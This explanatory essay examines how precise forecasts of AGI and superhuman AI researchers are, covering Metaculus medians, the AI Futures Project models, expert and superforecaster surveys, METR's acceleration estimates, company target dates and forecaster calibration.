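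A forecast can be checkable without being certain. *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* concerns a forecast that gives such AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, that forecaster gave the actual outcome a 75% chance, while someone who had said 90% gave it only 10%. The result would favour the first forecaster by 7.5 to 1, even though neither had ruled that outcome out.

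A reader responded to the 25% forecast by offering a bet, but wanted to settle what "knowledge work" meant and whether jobs created by 2030 would count. He also argued that if the forecaster believed his own numbers, he should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. That doesn't follow, because AI could become able to do most jobs years before employers use it for them. But the argument revealed an assumption about how quickly companies adopt AI, which both sides could have kept overlooking if nobody had named a year. Similarly, gjm could find the error in Valentin2026's hyperbola because the dates came with the code used to calculate them.

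Dates also help people plan. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* notes that informed estimates for human-level AI have ranged from a few decades to a thousand years, and that different time scales call for different policies. An early date can matter to planners even if they think it unlikely. Quiggin made this point about growth, and a simple example shows how large the effect can be. At 3% a year, an economy grows by 16% in five years. At 70% a year, it becomes 14 times as large. If the faster path has a 5% chance and the slower one 95%, the weighted average is 81% growth over the five years, most of which comes from the unlikely case.

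This defence supports forecasts with dates and probabilities, but it gives little reason to make the dates precise to the day. Suppose a government needs three years to set up a system for inspecting AI laboratories and wants to know how likely a singularity is before the system is ready. A forecast accurate to within a year would usually be enough to decide whether to start now. Knowing the exact day would change the decision only if that day fell very close to the three-year mark.

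## How precise are the forecasts made now?

Most people who forecast advanced AI today publish a range or a probability along with a date. Their central dates run from 2027 to 2050, with ranges years or decades wide. Most forecast milestones that might lead to the singularity, such as AI that can take over AI research, rather than the singularity itself.

### A date to the minute

The dates that look most precise come from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to submit one. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a single AI system will be able to pass a text-only Turing test, solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of August 2025, the combined forecast was 19 April 2027. Another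 copy of the page on Metaculus includes a time of day, 6:34 a.m. on 12 November 2027.

That particular morning is the median of the combined forecasts on the site, not a date anyone predicted. Each forecaster spreads probability over many dates, and the median is the moment with half of the combined probability before it and half after. Software can calculate it to the minute however widely the forecasts are spread. In August 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030, and 2.3% of the total lay beyond 2200. If each quarter of the probability is spread evenly over its days, the event had about a 1 in 380 chance of falling within three days of 19 April 2027.

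The median has also moved by much more than a few days. It was once 18 October 2025, according to Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a copy of a prediction market. The table shows later values, including an older set of quartiles from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Median | Time until the median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 21 months | September 2025 to May 2029 |
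| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | 24 months | – |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | – |

The median forecast moves later as time passes without the event, even if forecasters become no more doubtful, because the probability they gave to past dates shifts to future ones. If the forecasters of August 2025 had only ruled out each day as it passed, their median would have reached about the middle of 2029 by July 2026. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so something had made them expect the event sooner.

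### Different events

Metaculus also has a harder question, about the "first general AI system". According to a post copied by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the system must pass a tougher Turing test, have enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model Ferrari, and score highly on tests of academic knowledge and programming. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032, four years later than for the easier question. When the median was around mid-2030, the quartiles were December 2026 and March 2039, more than 12 years apart.

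The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. An "automated coder" exists when the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Companies don't face these choices, so people might disagree by months about when a milestone was reached, even after it has passed.

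The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much higher threshold. The institute asked a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters with strong records on other questions, about a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so an expert might expect the system in 2045 but give a later date because colleagues will take time to agree.

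| Forecast | Event | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | – |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 (middle half) |
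| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | – |

The forecasts depend on their conditions as much as their definitions. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long pause could delay the real date without making the forecast wrong. The experts' date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives only a rough estimate, with about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by around 2057.

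An older survey shows how much a question's wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and a 50% chance by 2116 that machines would be able to take over every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, and no difference in technology explains the 69-year gap between the two answers. That gap is three times the one between the earliest and latest central dates in the table above.

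Both answers had also changed since the 2022 survey, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026 with a central date of 2042. But it had collected the answers in December 2024, before METR's first paper on time horizons, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

### The same event, different evidence

Forecasters who agree on the event can still get different dates by extrapolating different things. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

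| What the method uses | Date |
|---|---|
| Runs of the AI Futures model that match METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress | February 2027 |
| AI's "research taste", or judgment about what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup of software research for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
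| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates differ by well over a year, although one group calculated them all for the same event and published them on the same day. Two of the methods give two dates each, depending on a further assumption.

The main reason for the new forecast was METR's November report on Anthropic's unpublished data. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR estimated that scores on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lifland and colleagues combined the 1.9 estimate with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast.

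Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report because it could help competitors. The published scores support the 1.9, but much less public evidence supports the 80%. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the same report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be.

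The blogger Zvi agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam preferred data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he found that at OpenAI, the length of research tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer, so Naam's measure is probably closer to what an automated researcher needs to do. But his data cover only a few months and don't include comparable figures from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

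Forecast dates also depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The AI Impacts survey's date for a similar definition was 2047. Most of the Epoch AI group said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People with such views may be more likely to volunteer for an AI forecasting exercise, so surveys of volunteers can produce early dates.

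### One model, several dates

Even if everyone agreed on the event and the method, the date would still depend on numbers that nobody knows well. In August, the AI Futures Project published a simple model for the automated coder with three inputs. The model starts from how much AI currently speeds up programmers and assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace them.

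Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, thought AI had made programmers twice as fast and that the extra speed doubled every five months. He thought AI could replace programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date would be May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. With the five-month doubling time, the date would be spring 2030 if programmers were only 1.04 times as fast in August, which Kokotajlo considered close to the lowest plausible figure. Even if he had the current speed and the 20-fold threshold exactly right, he would need to know the doubling time to within 17 hours to predict the date to within three days.

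A single model can also have more than one central date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop over the next few years, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a long tail of later dates moves a forecast's median later without changing its most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that running the model once with the median value for every input sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many runs.

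The modellers don't fully trust the output either. Brendan Halstead's results from the group's full model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. His caution was sensible, because METR's report less than three months later differed sharply from the model's forecast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November.

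The forecast of February 2027 comes from the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs describe a situation to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. If the cause was a faulty assumption about how AI speeds up research, that assumption also affects what these runs predict next.

### Targets and forecasts

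Companies also publish dates, but some are goals. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Gentle Light, a small news site, Altman called this an internal goal and said the company might fail to meet it. A goal doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is to succeed. Managers might choose a date they expect to miss, to make people work faster, or one they are almost sure to meet, because investors will be watching. Setting a goal can also make the company more likely to meet the date, since it assigns staff and computers to the work.

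Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis has admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. This is a reason to be careful with his date, though it doesn't make the date wrong.

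Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would take two to nine years. But the ratio comes from much shorter forecasts and may not hold for longer ones.

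### What calibration would require

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Suppose someone predicts the dates of ten events and claims to be 90% sure that each prediction is within three days. If they are well calibrated, they have a 93% chance of getting at least eight right, while someone who is right only half the time has a 5% chance. Ten results would therefore be a fairly good test, but the first singularity can provide only one. Collecting several forecasts of it doesn't help, because they would all be checked against the same event.

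Researchers can test forecasters on other AI questions instead. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus's combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.207. Perfect foresight would score 0 and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the forecast was only slightly better than guessing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters predicted 3.5, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

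Todd found the same bias more widely, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most. This may not justify moving every long-range date earlier, because forecasts made in the same period can all be too slow for one reason, such as an unexpected improvement in coding agents. A hundred misses may therefore provide little more information than one. Someone can also predict test scores very well and still be wrong about what those scores will lead to.

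Nobody can score a forecast that doesn't define its event. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". The Korean blogger Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI. The report does grade its own predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But without a definition, whoever grades "AGI 2027" will have to decide what it meant after seeing what happened.

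Revisions are another partial check on the forecasts. If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether they will next move their dates earlier or later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that people generally moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026. By November 2026, he and his co-authors gave such AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A change of direction is not a sign of bias, and new evidence should change a forecast. But when a central date can move by several years within one year, specifying the day or month adds almost no information.
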